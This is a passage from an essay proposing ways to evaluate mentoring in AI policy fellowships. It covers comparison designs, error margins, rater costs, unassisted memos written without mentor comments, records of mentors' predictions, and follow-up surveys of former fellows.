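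Because every fellow gets both kinds of advice, differences in talent between fellows mostly cancel out. Suppose that the difference between a fellow's two improvements has a standard deviation of two points. With 45 fellows, the margin of error on the average difference would be:

1.96 × 2 ÷ √45 ≈ 0.6 points

A real advantage of one point would therefore probably show up in a single cohort. The exercise produces 180 short texts. If two raters each spend ten minutes on every text, the rating takes 60 hours and costs $9,000 at $150 an hour.

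The choice of raters could decide the result, because a former official may favor whatever another former official suggested. One rater should come from government and one from AI research, and each memo should get separate scores for whether an office could act on it and whether its claims about AI are right. Mentors who are former officials may well raise the first score and lower the second. In that case, the program should keep them and strengthen the technical check.

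A mentor can also raise a memo's score by rewriting it, without teaching the fellow anything. To test for this, fellows should write another short memo in week 12 that nobody comments on. The program can compare it with a memo from week 1, although fellows will have improved for other reasons too. If some groups get their former official only in the second half of the program, it would be fairer to compare their week 6 memos with those from groups that already have one.

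Staff can also keep a record of mentors' predictions about institutions. If a mentor says a committee's first objection will be about cost, the fellow writes down the prediction and the date, and later adds what the committee said. After three or four cohorts, the program will have a few dozen predictions and some idea of which mentors' advice to trust on which subjects.

Job outcomes are still worth following, but not on the last day. More than half of the fellows in the latest IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, so many had probably not settled into their next job when the main program ended. Programs could ask every former fellow the same questions after one year and again after two:

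- What is your job, and does it involve AI policy?
- Has an office used something you wrote, and which one?
- Which piece of advice from the fellowship have you used in the past month?
- Which piece turned out to be wrong?

If several fellowships asked the same questions and assigned mentors by lottery, together they could reach 700 fellows in a few years instead of 16 years. Before its first cohort starts, each program should also write down what result would make it stop using outside mentors, because staff can find something encouraging in the results of almost any 45 people.
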